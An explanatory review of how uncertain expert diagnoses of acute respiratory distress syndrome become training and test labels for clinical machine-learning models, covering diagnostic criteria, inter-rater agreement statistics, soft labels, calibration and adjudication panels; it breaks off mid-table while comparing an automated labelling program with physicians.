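# Uncertain diagnostic labels in clinical machine learning: soft labels, calibration and evaluation, with acute respiratory distress syndrome as the main case

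## How an ARDS diagnosis becomes a training label

A diagnostic machine-learning model uses images, laboratory results or vital signs to estimate how likely a patient is to have a condition. Developers train it on past cases, each with a label that usually comes from a clinician. For many conditions, expert clinicians disagree about the same case, or agree that they are unsure. Developers then have to decide what the model should learn from that case. They also have to decide what counts as a correct answer when they test the model, because the test labels come from clinicians too.

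Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), an inflammatory lung injury, is a good condition for studying uncertain diagnostic labels. Reamaroon (2021), in *Label Uncertainty and Learning Using Partially Available Privileged Information*, treated it as a model for the many conditions where doctors have no routine standard test and are often unsure of the diagnosis.

### What ARDS is and why recognising it matters

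ARDS follows another illness or injury, such as pneumonia, sepsis, trauma, burns or inhaled stomach contents. Inflammation makes the small blood vessels in both lungs leak. Fluid builds up, the lungs grow heavier, and less air-filled tissue is left to take up oxygen. Morales, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Open-source computational pipeline flags instances of acute respiratory distress syndrome* that ARDS affects over 10% of intensive care patients and that over 40% of those affected die.

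Only two therapies have been shown to improve survival in ARDS, according to Char, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *External Validation of a Novel Lung Injury Prevention Score*. One is lung-protective ventilation, in which staff set the ventilator to deliver smaller breaths so that it doesn't overstretch the lung tissue that still works. The other is prone positioning, or turning the patient face down. But doctors often fail to recognise ARDS. Morales and colleagues wrote a program that applies the diagnostic criteria to old hospital records. When they tested it on records from an outside hospital, the documentation rate for ARDS there was 22.6%. They see this under-recognition as an important reason why doctors underuse both treatments, even when they believe in them. A model that flagged likely cases could help doctors recognise ARDS.

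### The criteria, measured and judged

Sabeti, Drews and colleagues point out in *Learning Using Partially Available Privileged Information and Label Uncertainty* that there is no gold standard for diagnosing ARDS. Doctors rely instead on an expert committee's definition. The ARDS Definition Task Force published the version known as the Berlin definition in *Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (2012). Its members considered also requiring CT scans and inflammatory or genetic markers, but they mostly rejected such measures because hospitals could not perform them routinely, they were unsafe for very sick patients, or nobody had shown that they were accurate enough.

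A second committee published a revision, the global definition, in 2024. The table sets the two side by side.

| Criterion | Berlin definition (2012) | Measured or judged | Global definition (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygenation | Ratio of arterial to inspired oxygen of 300 mm Hg or less, with at least 5 cm H2O of airway pressure | Measured | Also accepts a pulse oximeter reading, and patients on high-flow nasal oxygen |
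| Timing | Onset within a week of a known insult, or of new or worsening breathing symptoms | Partly judged | Same |
| Chest imaging | Opacities in both lungs on X-ray or CT, not fully explained by fluid around the lung, lung collapse or nodules | Judged | Also accepts ultrasound |
| Risk factor | A known trigger, or else an objective check, such as a heart ultrasound, to help exclude a cardiac cause | Judged | An acute trigger |
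| Origin of the fluid | Respiratory failure not fully explained by heart failure or fluid overload | Judged | Heart failure or fluid overload not the primary cause |

The oxygenation ratio is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A patient with an arterial oxygen pressure of 80 mm Hg who is breathing 50% oxygen has a ratio of 80 / 0.5 = 160. The Berlin definition grades severity by this ratio alone. A ratio above 200 and up to 300 is mild, above 100 and up to 200 is moderate, and 100 or below is severe. In the Task Force's pooled patient data, mortality was 27%, 32% and 45% respectively. The ratio depends partly on treatment, because the pressure that a ventilator holds in the lungs between breaths can change it markedly, so the definition sets a minimum for that pressure.

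The other criteria require a person's interpretation. For timing, somebody has to decide which event to count from. For imaging, they have to decide whether hazy patches appear on both sides of the X-ray and whether something other than ARDS explains them. The Task Force knew that readers agreed poorly on this under the previous definition, from 1994, and responded with clearer wording and a set of example X-rays. The hardest decision may be about the role of heart failure, which also pushes fluid into the lungs and can coexist with ARDS. The Berlin definition leaves this to the treating physician's judgement, "using all available data".

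*A New Global Definition of Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (Matthay, Arabi and colleagues, 2024) mostly widened the measured criteria and left those that depend on judgement almost unchanged. It includes patients on nasal oxygen at 30 litres a minute or more, whom the Berlin definition left out because they were not on a ventilator or a pressurised mask. It also allows an oxygenation ratio calculated from a pulse oximeter reading, with a threshold of 315, as long as the oxygen saturation is 97% or lower. In hospitals with few resources, it drops the requirements for airway pressure, oxygen flow and specific devices. The committee acknowledged that readers agree poorly on bilateral opacities but kept the X-ray, partly because it is the most common form of imaging in critically ill patients. It also noted that the tissue damage typical of ARDS is not always present and is not necessary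 for the diagnosis, so even a biopsy would not settle every dispute.

The revision matters for model training because the same patient can be labelled differently under different definitions. Plantinga, Klompmaker and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Lung Ultrasound in the New Definitions*, found that accepting ultrasound increases the number of patients who count as having ARDS.

### From a patient's chart to a row of data

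The easiest way to label old records is to check whether the treating doctor wrote down "ARDS". If documentation is as patchy as Morales and colleagues found, this would label many real cases as negative. Another easy method is to apply the oxygen and pressure thresholds automatically and skip the criteria that require judgment. Marshall, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Improving retrospective ARDS case-finding using a simple 72-h physiologic persistence rule*, warn that this can produce false positives, because brief drops in oxygen are common in intensive care and often have nothing to do with ARDS.

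Many research groups therefore use expert chart review, despite the effort it takes. In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman with pneumonia spends five days on a ventilator. Months later, two or three physicians trained in intensive care separately review her X-rays, history, laboratory results and any heart ultrasound. Each decides whether she developed ARDS, how confident they are, and at what hour she first met the criteria.

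Sabeti and colleagues turned reviews of this kind, on 485 patients at the University of Michigan, into training data. They extracted 25 clinical variables, such as heart rate, white blood cell count and ventilator pressures, every two hours. They labelled each row of data negative if it came before the onset time and positive if it came after. Five days of the invented patient's stay would give 60 rows. If the reviewers place the onset 36 hours in, the first 18 rows are negative and the other 42 are positive. If they place it 12 hours later, six rows change from positive to negative. Because dozens of labels depend on one expert judgement, any error in that judgement is repeated across multiple rows.

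When the model reads X-rays, each image is a row of its own. Sjoding, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning to detect acute respiratory distress syndrome on chest radiographs*, trained a neural network on 8,072 X-rays from 1,778 Michigan patients, with at least two physicians rating each image. The physicians used a scale from 1 to 8:

- 1 means confidently not ARDS.
- 4 and 5 mean that the findings are equivocal, leaning towards "no" and "yes" respectively.
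- 8 means confidently ARDS.

Sjoding and colleagues gave the scale no middle value so that every physician would have to decide for or against ARDS while still recording how sure they were. The physicians also had the rest of the patient's record, which the network did not. A rating could therefore depend on findings from a heart ultrasound or a laboratory test that are not visible in the image.

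The usual next step is to reduce the ratings to a binary label, which discards most of this detail. In *Leveraging Multi-Annotator Label Uncertainties as Privileged Information for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, Gao, Wittrup and Najarian (2024) did this for 3,055 Michigan X-rays, each rated by two to four physicians. They averaged each image's ratings and labelled the image negative if the average was below 4.5 and positive otherwise, which gave 933 positives and 2,122 negatives. An image with two ratings, a 4 and a 5, averages exactly 4.5 and is therefore labelled as ARDS.

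Suppose three physicians rate a chest X-ray 6, 5 and 4. The physician who gave the 6 leans only mildly towards ARDS. The other two find the image equivocal, and the one who gave the 4 is on the negative side. Because the mean is 5, the usual rule labels the image positive, just as it would an X-ray that all three rate 8. A small change in one physician's rating could also reverse the label. If the 6 had been a 4, the mean would have been 4.33 and the image would have been labelled negative.

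### What the model does with the label

In supervised learning, a program adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model's outputs are close to the labels of the training cases. A hard label is either 1 (positive) or 0 (negative), while a soft label is a probability between 0 and 1. For the X-ray rated 6, 5 and 4, one possible soft label is 0.67, because two of the three physicians favored ARDS.

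To know how far an output is from its label, the program needs a loss, a number that grows as the match gets worse. The standard choice for diagnosis is cross-entropy. If the label is $y$ and the model's predicted probability is $p$, the loss for that case is

$$L = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right].$$

With the hard label $y = 1$, the second term vanishes and the loss is $-\ln p$. A prediction of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, while a prediction of 0.67 gives a loss of 0.41. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty even though the physicians were uncertain about the X-ray. With the soft label 0.67, a prediction of 0.99 gives a loss of about 1.5, and the loss is lowest, at about 0.64, when the model also predicts 0.67. This minimum is not zero because no single probability can match a split opinion perfectly.

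Researchers then score the finished model on cases it did not see in training, most commonly with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives that the model correctly flags against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, at every possible cutoff. The area under it equals the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network that Sjoding and colleagues built reached 0.92 on its Michigan test set. By contrast, the Berlin severity bands predicted death with an AUROC of only 0.577 in the Task Force's data. The ordinary AUROC requires every test case to be either positive or negative. Under the 4.5 rule, the X-ray rated 6, 5 and 4 would count as positive, so ranking it below some clear negatives would lower the AUROC as much as ranking an X-ray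 that everyone rated 8 below them.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model halved all its probabilities, its AUROC would stay the same, but a doctor who read "40%" instead of "80%" might act very differently. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that 70% predictions come true 70% of the time. To check this, researchers group cases by predicted probability and plot the share of positive labels in each group, which for a calibrated model falls on the diagonal. A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Morales and colleagues trained a classifier to find bilateral opacities in the text of radiology reports. On outside data it had a respectable AUROC of 0.88 but was generally overconfident, except at probabilities below 10%. For ARDS, the positive labels counted in a calibration check come from applying a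 rule to expert judgements.

Kappa measures agreement between raters beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose two physicians each call 30% of X-rays positive. They would agree on 58% of them by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.40, which is much weaker agreement than 75% suggests. The average kappa among physicians in the dataset of Gao and colleagues was 0.366 after the 4.5 cut.

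With that much disagreement, X-rays like the one rated 6, 5 and 4 are probably not rare, and researchers hold three views about how to use them in training. The first is that experts should settle on one label for each case, by discussion, a vote or some other rule, and that the model should train on that label. The second is that the patient either has ARDS or does not, and that a statistical model should infer which is true from the physicians' fallible readings. The third is that the spread of expert opinion is itself worth learning, so the model should train on a soft label that preserves it.

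## Why expert clinicians disagree, and how much

Two physicians might disagree about an X-ray because the image is poor, because one of them misread it, or because the ARDS definition does not say exactly what counts. A third opinion would help with a misreading, but it would not improve the image or clarify the definition. The reason for the disagreement therefore partly determines whether developers should settle on one label, infer an unobserved true label or keep the range of opinions. The physicians' ratings alone rarely show that reason.

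### How often physicians agree about ARDS

Sjoding, Hofer and colleagues (2018), in *Interobserver Reliability of the Berlin ARDS Definition*, studied 205 patients with low blood oxygen in four intensive care units. Three clinicians independently reviewed each patient's record. Their agreement on the diagnosis had a kappa of 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.59). The clinicians also noted which criteria each patient met, which let the researchers trace disagreements to specific criteria. Different readings of the chest images explained 67% of the disagreements. Disagreement over whether the patient had a risk factor explained 15%, and disagreement over whether heart failure or excess fluid was the cause explained 7%.

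Even when a clinician diagnosed ARDS with high confidence, the other reviewers of the same record did not always agree. All of them agreed in 72% of reviews, and at least one rejected the diagnosis in the other 28%.

Agreement was even lower on the Michigan X-rays, with an average kappa of about 0.37. Gao and colleagues calculated kappa for each pair among the 14 physicians, using the images both had rated. Judging individual X-rays, as these physicians did, may be harder than judging whole hospital stays, but the two groups of patients also differed, so the gap between 0.37 and 0.50 is hard to interpret.

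The largest of these studies by number of patients, *Differences between Patients in Whom Physicians Agree and Disagree about the Diagnosis*, came from the same group that measured the 0.50. Critical care physicians reviewed 738 patients on ventilators. According to Kallet's *Finding a Consensus on ARDS Diagnostics*, the panel had 13 physicians, of whom seven were advanced trainees and six were faculty members. They completed more than 1,800 reviews, or about two and a half per patient. The researchers used these reviews to estimate each patient's probability of having ARDS. They counted a probability above 80% as agreed ARDS, below 20% as no ARDS, and anything in between as disputed.

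| | Agreed ARDS | Disputed | No ARDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 110 (15%) | 100 (14%) | 528 (72%) |
| Mean days of severe oxygen shortage | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Died in hospital (95% confidence interval) | 37% (28–46%) | 35% (26–44%) | 19% (15–22%) |

There were almost as many disputed cases as agreed ones. On most measures, the disputed patients had weaker evidence of ARDS than the agreed patients. Kallet reports that 49% of them had pneumonia, against 75% of the agreed patients, and that 23% had bilateral airspace disease on X-ray, against 70%. The researchers concluded that physicians disagree partly because they have to divide a continuous spectrum of illness into two groups. Patients at the ends of the spectrum were much easier to classify. For example, none of the patients who had neither pneumonia nor shock and whose oxygenation ratio never fell below 180 had ARDS.

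Mortality did not follow that gradient. Disputed patients died about as often as agreed ones, and nearly twice as often as patients without ARDS. With only about 100 patients in each of the disputed and agreed groups, the true difference between them could be more than ten percentage points in either direction. Similar mortality also doesn't prove that the disputed patients had ARDS, because people die of severe pneumonia or heart failure without it. But the disputed patients were clearly very sick, and a developer who drops disputed cases to get cleaner training data will lose these patients. Kallet argues from the same figures that doctors should worry less about being certain of the diagnosis and more about whether the patient is severely inflamed and whether the ventilator is injuring the lungs.

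### Where the disagreement comes from

There are at least six sources of uncertainty in an ARDS label, and they respond to different remedies.

| Source | ARDS example | Would more raters reduce it? | Would more evidence reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or poor evidence | An X-ray does not show patches that are visible on a CT scan | No | Yes |
| Vague criteria | The definition does not state how much of each lung must be hazy | No | No |
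| A rater's slip | A tired reviewer overlooks haze in the left lung | Yes | No |
| Different thresholds | One physician counts faint haze as an opacity and another does not | Partly | Only if it makes the case clear-cut |
| Uncertain time of onset | Oxygen falls on Monday, but nobody takes an X-ray until Tuesday | Partly | Yes |
| Knowledge of later events | A reviewer rates Monday's X-ray after reading Thursday's heart ultrasound | No | No |

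**Missing or poor evidence.** In *Agreement between chest radiograph and computed tomography*, Caldonazzo, Herpe and colleagues (2026) studied 277 patients in Poitiers who met all the non-imaging Berlin criteria and had an X-ray and a CT scan within a day of each other. Two radiologists read the CT scans and found ARDS in 223 patients. Two intensive care physicians, reading the X-rays independently, identified 80% and 78% of those cases, but only 67% and 54% when the disease was confined to the lower parts of the lungs. If both physicians miss a patch of disease because the X-ray doesn't show it, they will agree with each other but both be wrong according to the CT scan.

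Even the measurements used to diagnose ARDS can be poor evidence. *Screening of ARDS patients using standardized ventilator settings* (2004) tested 41 patients who had met the criteria for ARDS, all on the same ventilator settings. After half an hour on pure oxygen, 58.5% no longer met the oxygenation threshold then in use, because their original oxygenation ratios had depended partly on how staff had set the ventilator.

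**Vague criteria.** The Berlin definition gives no minimum size for the opacities, so Caldonazzo and colleagues had to choose one for the Poitiers data. They counted a patient as positive if haze filled at least 25% of a quadrant on each side. When they raised the minimum to 50%, the number of patients with ARDS fell from 223 to 131 on the same scans. Better scans would not have shown which cutoff was right.

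Peng, Qian and colleagues (2017), in *Does training improve diagnostic accuracy and inter-rater agreement*, tested whether the Berlin Task Force's 12 example X-rays helped. They asked 286 intensive care physicians in China to classify the 12 images as consistent with ARDS, inconsistent with it or equivocal, then gave them a training session of at least 90 minutes and tested them again two months later. The physicians matched the Task Force's answers 42% of the time before training and 55% after. Their agreement with one another barely changed, with kappa going from 0.13 to 0.18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did worst on the four images for which the Task Force's answer was "equivocal", getting 22.5% right before training and 40% after.

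A **slip** is an error that the rater would correct on a second look. To measure slips, researchers have to show the same rater the same case twice. In the M-Path study of skin biopsies, each pathologist read the same 48 glass slides twice, at least eight months apart (*Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*). The ARDS studies above compared different physicians with each other, so their figures don't separate slips from other causes of disagreement.

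Slips are what extra raters are best at removing, because two people are unlikely to make the same one. A standard formula from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the expected gain. If single ratings have reliability $r$, and the raters' errors are independent, the average of $k$ ratings has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

If we use the Berlin definition's kappa of 0.50 as $r$, three raters should reach 1.5 / 2, or 0.75, which is the value Sjoding and colleagues reported for combining three reviews. Reaching 0.90 would take nine raters. With the 0.37 from the Michigan X-rays, three raters would reach only about 0.64.

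This kind of reliability means that one panel of three raters would usually agree with another. It doesn't measure errors that all the raters share, such as missing a patch that nobody can see on an X-ray.

**Different thresholds.** In the study of 738 patients, the share of cases that a physician called ARDS ranged from 9% to 47%. Experience seems to have mattered, as Kallet gives average rates of 34% for faculty who had worked on ARDS trials, 30% for other faculty and 20% for trainees. But differences between clinicians accounted for only 7% of the total variation in diagnoses, so a physician's general strictness probably matters less than how they read a particular case. The range was probably also wide because each physician reviewed only about 140 of the patients on average, so some had sicker patients than others.

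Adding raters brings the pooled label closer to the group's average threshold, but that average may still be wrong. A panel of trainees, however large, would probably have labelled fewer of these patients positive than a panel of trial investigators.

Clinicians agreed more closely on the time of onset. When ARDS developed in the first 48 hours in hospital, the clinicians in the study of 205 patients placed its onset a median of five hours apart. With one row of data every two hours, that affects two or three labels. The Berlin definition leaves some room for this because, as *Machine Learning Methods to Predict Acute Respiratory Failure* points out, people interpret "acute onset" differently. More frequent X-rays and blood tests would narrow the gap, but they wouldn't close it if the lungs worsen gradually, with no single hour at which the syndrome begins.

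**Knowledge of later events.** Reviewers of old records usually know more than the doctor at the bedside did. The Michigan physicians, for instance, had the rest of the patient's record. A reviewer who is unsure about Monday's X-ray may reasonably decide that it showed heart failure after reading that the patient's lungs cleared on Wednesday, following drugs to remove excess fluid. The new label may well be closer to the truth, but it relies on information that isn't available to a model that has to give an answer on Monday.

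Adding raters doesn't solve this problem, since all of them can read the same record. They may even agree more than they otherwise would, because they have all seen how the case turned out. Giving reviewers more of the later record makes the problem worse. The direct remedy is to hide everything recorded after the time when the model is supposed to make its prediction.

### Why one kappa can have many causes

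Kappa reduces the disagreement between clinicians to one number. In a hypothetical example, two physicians at each of three hospitals each read 100 X-rays, and kappa is about 0.5 at every hospital.

- At the hospital with bad equipment, 50 images are clear and the physicians agree on all of them. The other 50 are so blurred that both physicians guess, and they agree on 25 by luck. They agree on 75 in total.
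- At the hospital with tired physicians, every image is clear, but each physician misreads about 15% of them at random. They again agree on about 75.
- At the hospital with a strict physician and a lenient one, the images are clear and nobody slips. The strict physician calls 37 positive. The lenient one calls the same 37 positive, plus another 26. They agree on 74.

A developer who saw only the kappa could not tell these hospitals apart, yet the best label is different in each. For the blurred images, a label of 0.5 accurately reflects the uncertainty, and a third physician would only add another guess. For the tired physicians, a majority vote among three would cut the error rate from about 15% to about 6%. For the strict and lenient pair, voting between the two cannot settle the 26 disputed images, which need a decision about what counts as ARDS.

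Ratings with more than two levels can help separate the causes of disagreement. On the eight-point Michigan scale, clinicians should give blurred images 4s and 5s, while a slip is more likely to produce a confident 8 from one clinician and a confident 1 from another. Cutting the scale at 4.5 before calculating kappa loses this information, because a 4 and a 5 then count as the same disagreement as a 1 and an 8.

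Kappa also depends on which patients are in the study. The two Poitiers physicians matched the CT diagnosis in 75% and 78% of patients, but their kappas against CT were 0.29 and 0.44. Because 81% of the patients had ARDS on CT, a physician who often diagnoses ARDS will often be right by chance. The physician with the lower kappa diagnosed it more often, so the agreement expected by chance was 64%, against 61% for the other. When chance agreement is that high, a few points of accuracy change kappa a lot.

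The choice of images also affects measured agreement. Peng and colleagues used a set in which a third of the X-rays were equivocal by design, and found a kappa of 0.13. They cite an earlier study in which 21 experts read 28 randomly selected X-rays under the 1994 definition and reached a kappa of 0.55. Because the images, the readers and the number of answer options also differed between the studies, the lower kappa does not show that the Berlin definition made agreement worse.

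Comparisons across diseases need the same care. *Discordant identification of pediatric severe sepsis by research and clinical definitions* screened 6,925 children in intensive care and compared the treating physicians' diagnoses of severe sepsis with formal criteria. The two matched for 94% of the children, but most of the children plainly did not have sepsis. Of the 706 children identified by at least one method, only 43% were identified by both. Kappa for the whole comparison was 0.57. Some researchers use another coefficient to avoid kappa's dependence on case mix. In *Interrater reliability of the 2015 pediatric acute lung injury*, two physicians disagreed about 37 of 191 children with possible ARDS, and Gwet's agreement coefficient was 0.74. This measure corrects for chance differently and often comes out higher than kappa, so the 0.74 does not show that paediatric ARDS is easier to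 diagnose than the adult form. Differing interpretations of chest X-rays were again the main cause, accounting for 56.8% of the disagreements.

Melanoma, a skin cancer, is a useful comparison because pathologists can examine the tissue itself. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which kappa averaged about 0.5, much the same as for ARDS. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, two specialists re-examined 121 moles and melanomas that other pathologists had already diagnosed, and kappa was 0.48. The final diagnosis was radically different in a quarter of cases, and the specialists judged five growths first diagnosed as harmless to be melanoma.

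Much of the disagreement is about borderline cases. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* reports that in the M-Path study pathologists agreed only 50% of the time on cases between a severely abnormal mole and a thin, early melanoma. They agreed much more often on growths that were clearly benign or clearly malignant. The same review describes a study in which pathologists reassessed biopsies 20 years after the original diagnosis, without seeing the first result. About a third of the growths first classed as unusual moles were now classed as melanoma. The tissue had not changed, so the most likely explanation is that pathologists had lowered their threshold. Even with a biopsy, which supplies evidence that an X-ray lacks, pathologists still have to choose where to set that threshold. Lionetti and colleagues note that experts also disagree about the severity of diabetic retinopathy, which doctors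 assess from photographs of the retina.

### What mislabelled patients do to a study

Disagreement about who has ARDS can make a treatment look less effective in a clinical trial. *Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome Measurement Error* estimates this effect by simulation. The researchers simulated patients with and without ARDS, and reviewers who diagnosed them with varying reliability. Patients diagnosed with ARDS then entered a simulated trial of an ARDS treatment. When the reviewers were perfect, the treatment reduced mortality by 15.2 percentage points. When kappa between reviewers fell to 0.51, about the level that Sjoding and colleagues found for real clinicians, the apparent benefit shrank to 10.9 points.

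The treatment itself was no weaker. The trial had enrolled patients without ARDS, who had nothing to gain from it. If a share $q$ of the enrolled patients truly has ARDS, and the treatment does nothing for the others, then

$$\text{observed benefit} = q \times \text{true benefit}.$$

On this rough reasoning, we would expect a fall from 15.2 to 10.9 if about 72% of the patients in the trial had ARDS.

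The number of patients a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so even a modest drop in the apparent benefit calls for many more patients. In the simulation, a trial that needed 1,400 patients with perfect diagnosis needed more than 1,900 when kappa was 0.72, which is fairly good agreement. By the inverse-square rule, an increase of that size corresponds to a loss of only about 14% of the apparent benefit. The increase also depended on how common ARDS was among the candidates. When few of them have ARDS, the same false-positive rate means that a larger share of enrolled patients don't have it.

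The researchers found a similar weakening in studies of risk factors, where the reviewers' diagnosis is the outcome. Suppose ARDS develops in 20% of patients who inhaled stomach contents and 10% of those who did not, so the true risk is twice as high in the first group. If reviewers diagnose ARDS in 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who do not, they will report it in 24% of the first group (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) and 17% of the second (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), and the risk will appear only 1.4 times as high. A diagnostic model learns from such associations, so random errors in its training labels tend to make informative signs look less informative than they are.

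These calculations all assume that each patient either has ARDS or does not, and that reviewers sometimes get it wrong. That assumption holds in a simulation, where the researchers set the true answer. It may not hold for the 100 disputed patients in the study of 738. If ARDS is a continuous spectrum, some of them may have no true yes-or-no status.

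## The first view: settle each case on one label

Some patients may lie between having ARDS and not having it, but clinicians still have to make yes-or-no decisions about them, such as whether to turn them face down or enrol them in a trial. On the first view, training labels should be just as definite, so experts should settle each case on one label before training starts.

### The case for one label

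The need to make a yes-or-no decision about treatment is the most intuitive reason to settle each case on one label, but it is a weak one, because the probability at which clinicians would treat depends on the patient. *Clinical validation of an AI-based blood testing device for diagnosis and prognosis* (Liesenfeld, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 153 US clinicians about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On average, the clinicians would start antibiotics once the probability of infection passed 69%, but the threshold was 55% for severely ill patients and 84% for mildly ill ones. By these thresholds, a patient with a 70% chance of infection should get antibiotics if severely ill but not if mildly ill. A doctor who knows only that an expert said "infected" cannot make that distinction. This doesn't rule out yes-or-no labels, since a model trained on them can still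 output a probability.

Regulators and trialists have a better reason to settle each case on one label. To judge a new test, they need a reference standard that nobody can adjust after seeing the results. Liesenfeld and colleagues planned their study of an infection test in detailed discussions with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which cleared the test in January 2025. Physicians who did not know the test results made the diagnoses that served as the reference standard. A trial of an ARDS treatment likewise needs one entry rule for every hospital, or its result will be hard to apply elsewhere.

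The best-supported argument for this view is that much disagreement is avoidable error. *Improvement of an interobserver agreement of ARDS diagnosis by adding additional imaging* (Hagens, Van der Ven and colleagues, 2022) compared several sources of diagnosis with the final answer of a three-expert panel. Individual experts matched the panel in 72% to 86% of patients, but their own votes had helped decide its answer. The treating doctors matched it in 57%, only slightly more than the 54% that a doctor who never diagnosed ARDS would have matched. However, some treating doctors may have recognised ARDS without writing it down.

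### How a panel reaches one label

Researchers call the process of turning several expert readings into one label adjudication. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies that relied on it and found 17 different combinations of steps. A careful version goes roughly like this:

1. The researchers choose a panel. Most of the panels had two or three members, and an odd number makes voting easier.
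2. They decide what the panel may see. If the panel sees the result of the test under study, its diagnosis will tend to agree with that test, which makes the test look too accurate. Researchers call this incorporation bias.
3. Each member reviews the case alone and records a diagnosis.
4. If the members agree, their answer becomes the label. If not, the researchers take a vote, ask another expert or hold a meeting.

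A vote is quick and keeps the members independent. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, five emergency physicians read ECGs separately, and any answer with at least three votes became the label. A cardiologist decided the cases without a majority and checked a random sample of the ECGs that the majority had called negative, in case most readers had missed something.

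In a meeting, one member can point out a finding that the others overlooked, but a senior or confident member can talk the others out of a correct answer. Bertens and colleagues found that 51 studies decided cases in a group meeting and 17 combined individual diagnoses. They concluded that nobody had yet shown which method works better. Only 29 of the 81 studies explained how the panel handled disagreement, so readers often cannot judge for themselves.

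Training the raters could prevent some disagreements, but the ARDS course that Peng and colleagues tested barely improved agreement. Hagens and colleagues think the X-rays are part of the problem. Patients on ventilators lie on their backs and don't take a deep breath for the picture, and the image flattens a three-dimensional lung, so structures overlap. The obvious next step is to give the experts better images.

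### Three experts, 401 patients and better images

Hagens and colleagues did this with 401 ventilated patients at two Dutch hospitals. Three experts who regularly recruit patients for ARDS trials separately reviewed chest X-rays, then lung ultrasound or CT where available. For the X-rays and CT scans, they answered yes or no to whether both lungs had opacities consistent with ARDS. They then rated their confidence that the patient had ARDS on an eight-grade scale like the Michigan one, from confident "no" to confident "yes".

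The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between patients:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{patients}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{patients}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variation due to some experts being stricter than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}$ is the remaining variation, including mistakes and different readings of particular cases. A value of 1 means the experts always agree.

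| Images available | Yes/no rating | Eight-grade rating (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First X-ray | 0.23 | 0.25 (0.07–0.41) |
| With ultrasound | Not asked | 0.49 (0.29–0.63) |
| With CT | 0.42 | 0.49 (0.34–0.61) |

Better images improved agreement much more than a finer scale did. The finer scale raised agreement by only 0.02 on the first X-ray, and that gain is hard to interpret because the experts answered a slightly different question for each rating. CT roughly doubled agreement, although the confidence intervals are wide. By the Spearman–Brown formula, three experts with only an X-ray would reach a combined reliability of about 0.50, the same as one expert with a CT scan. Three experts with CT scans would reach about 0.74.

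Still, the best single-rater figure was 0.49, so about half of the variation in ratings did not come from differences between patients. This seriously weakens the hope that better evidence will end disagreement, because CT is already the most detailed lung imaging that hospitals routinely have. CT did raise individual experts' confidence to moderate or high in 63% of the reviews where they had been unsure about the X-ray. But more confident experts can still disagree, and they probably will if the definition doesn't state how much haze counts.

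The researchers then wrote a rule to give each patient one label. It sorted each set of three confidence grades into "ARDS", "no ARDS" or "uncertain". Grades of 7, 5 and 5 counted as ARDS, because one expert was fairly confident and the others leaned the same way. Grades of 6, 5 and 4, like those for the X-ray in the earlier example, would count as uncertain because nobody was confident. The rule used the CT grades unless they were missing or uncertain, in which case it used the X-ray grades.

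This settled 249 patients and left 152, or 38%, uncertain. The three experts met, reviewed everything again and labelled 73 of the 152 "likely ARDS" and 79 "likely no ARDS". About four in ten of the 185 patients in the final ARDS count got their label at that meeting.

Hagens and colleagues checked the labels against oxygenation, which was worse in the patients labelled as having ARDS than in the others (median ratio 118 against 193). This is only partly reassuring, because the experts had the patients' clinical data when they made the diagnosis.

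### Letting software apply the rule

If experts apply the same definition differently, a program could apply it the same way every time. Morales and colleagues, at Northwestern University, built one that works through the Berlin criteria in order:

1. It finds ventilated adults whose oxygenation ratio was 300 or less with enough airway pressure.
2. A classifier reads the radiology reports for signs of opacities in both lungs. The report and the low oxygen reading must fall within 48 hours of each other.
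3. A second classifier looks for pneumonia in the doctors' notes, and keyword searches look for other triggers, such as sepsis. A patient with any trigger in the right period counts as having ARDS.
4. For patients with no trigger, the program looks for heart failure in the notes, heart ultrasound reports and a blood test. Those with heart failure count as negative and the rest as positive.

The researchers trained the first classifier on 12,623 reports from two Chicago-area hospitals. It uses the 200 most frequent words and word pairs, so people can check which terms its answers depend on. The whole program processes hundreds of hospital stays in under five minutes.

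The researchers compared the program's labels with those of physicians who had reviewed the same records. Across 943 hospital stays in Chicago, the program found 95.4% of the positive cases (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 86.5% of the negative ones (its specificity), but some of its training reports came from these same stays. The fairer test used 100 stays from a Boston hospital that had supplied no training data. There, one critical care physician's labels were the reference standard, and a second physician, trained in internal medicine, reviewed the same records.

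| Compared with the critical care physician | Program | Internal medicine physician |
|---|---|---|
| ARDS cases found (of 31) | 29 (93.5%) | 26 (83.9%) |
| Patients without ARDS correctly cleared (of 69) | 57 (82.6%) | 66 (95.7%) |
| Total matching labels (of 100) | 86 | 92 |

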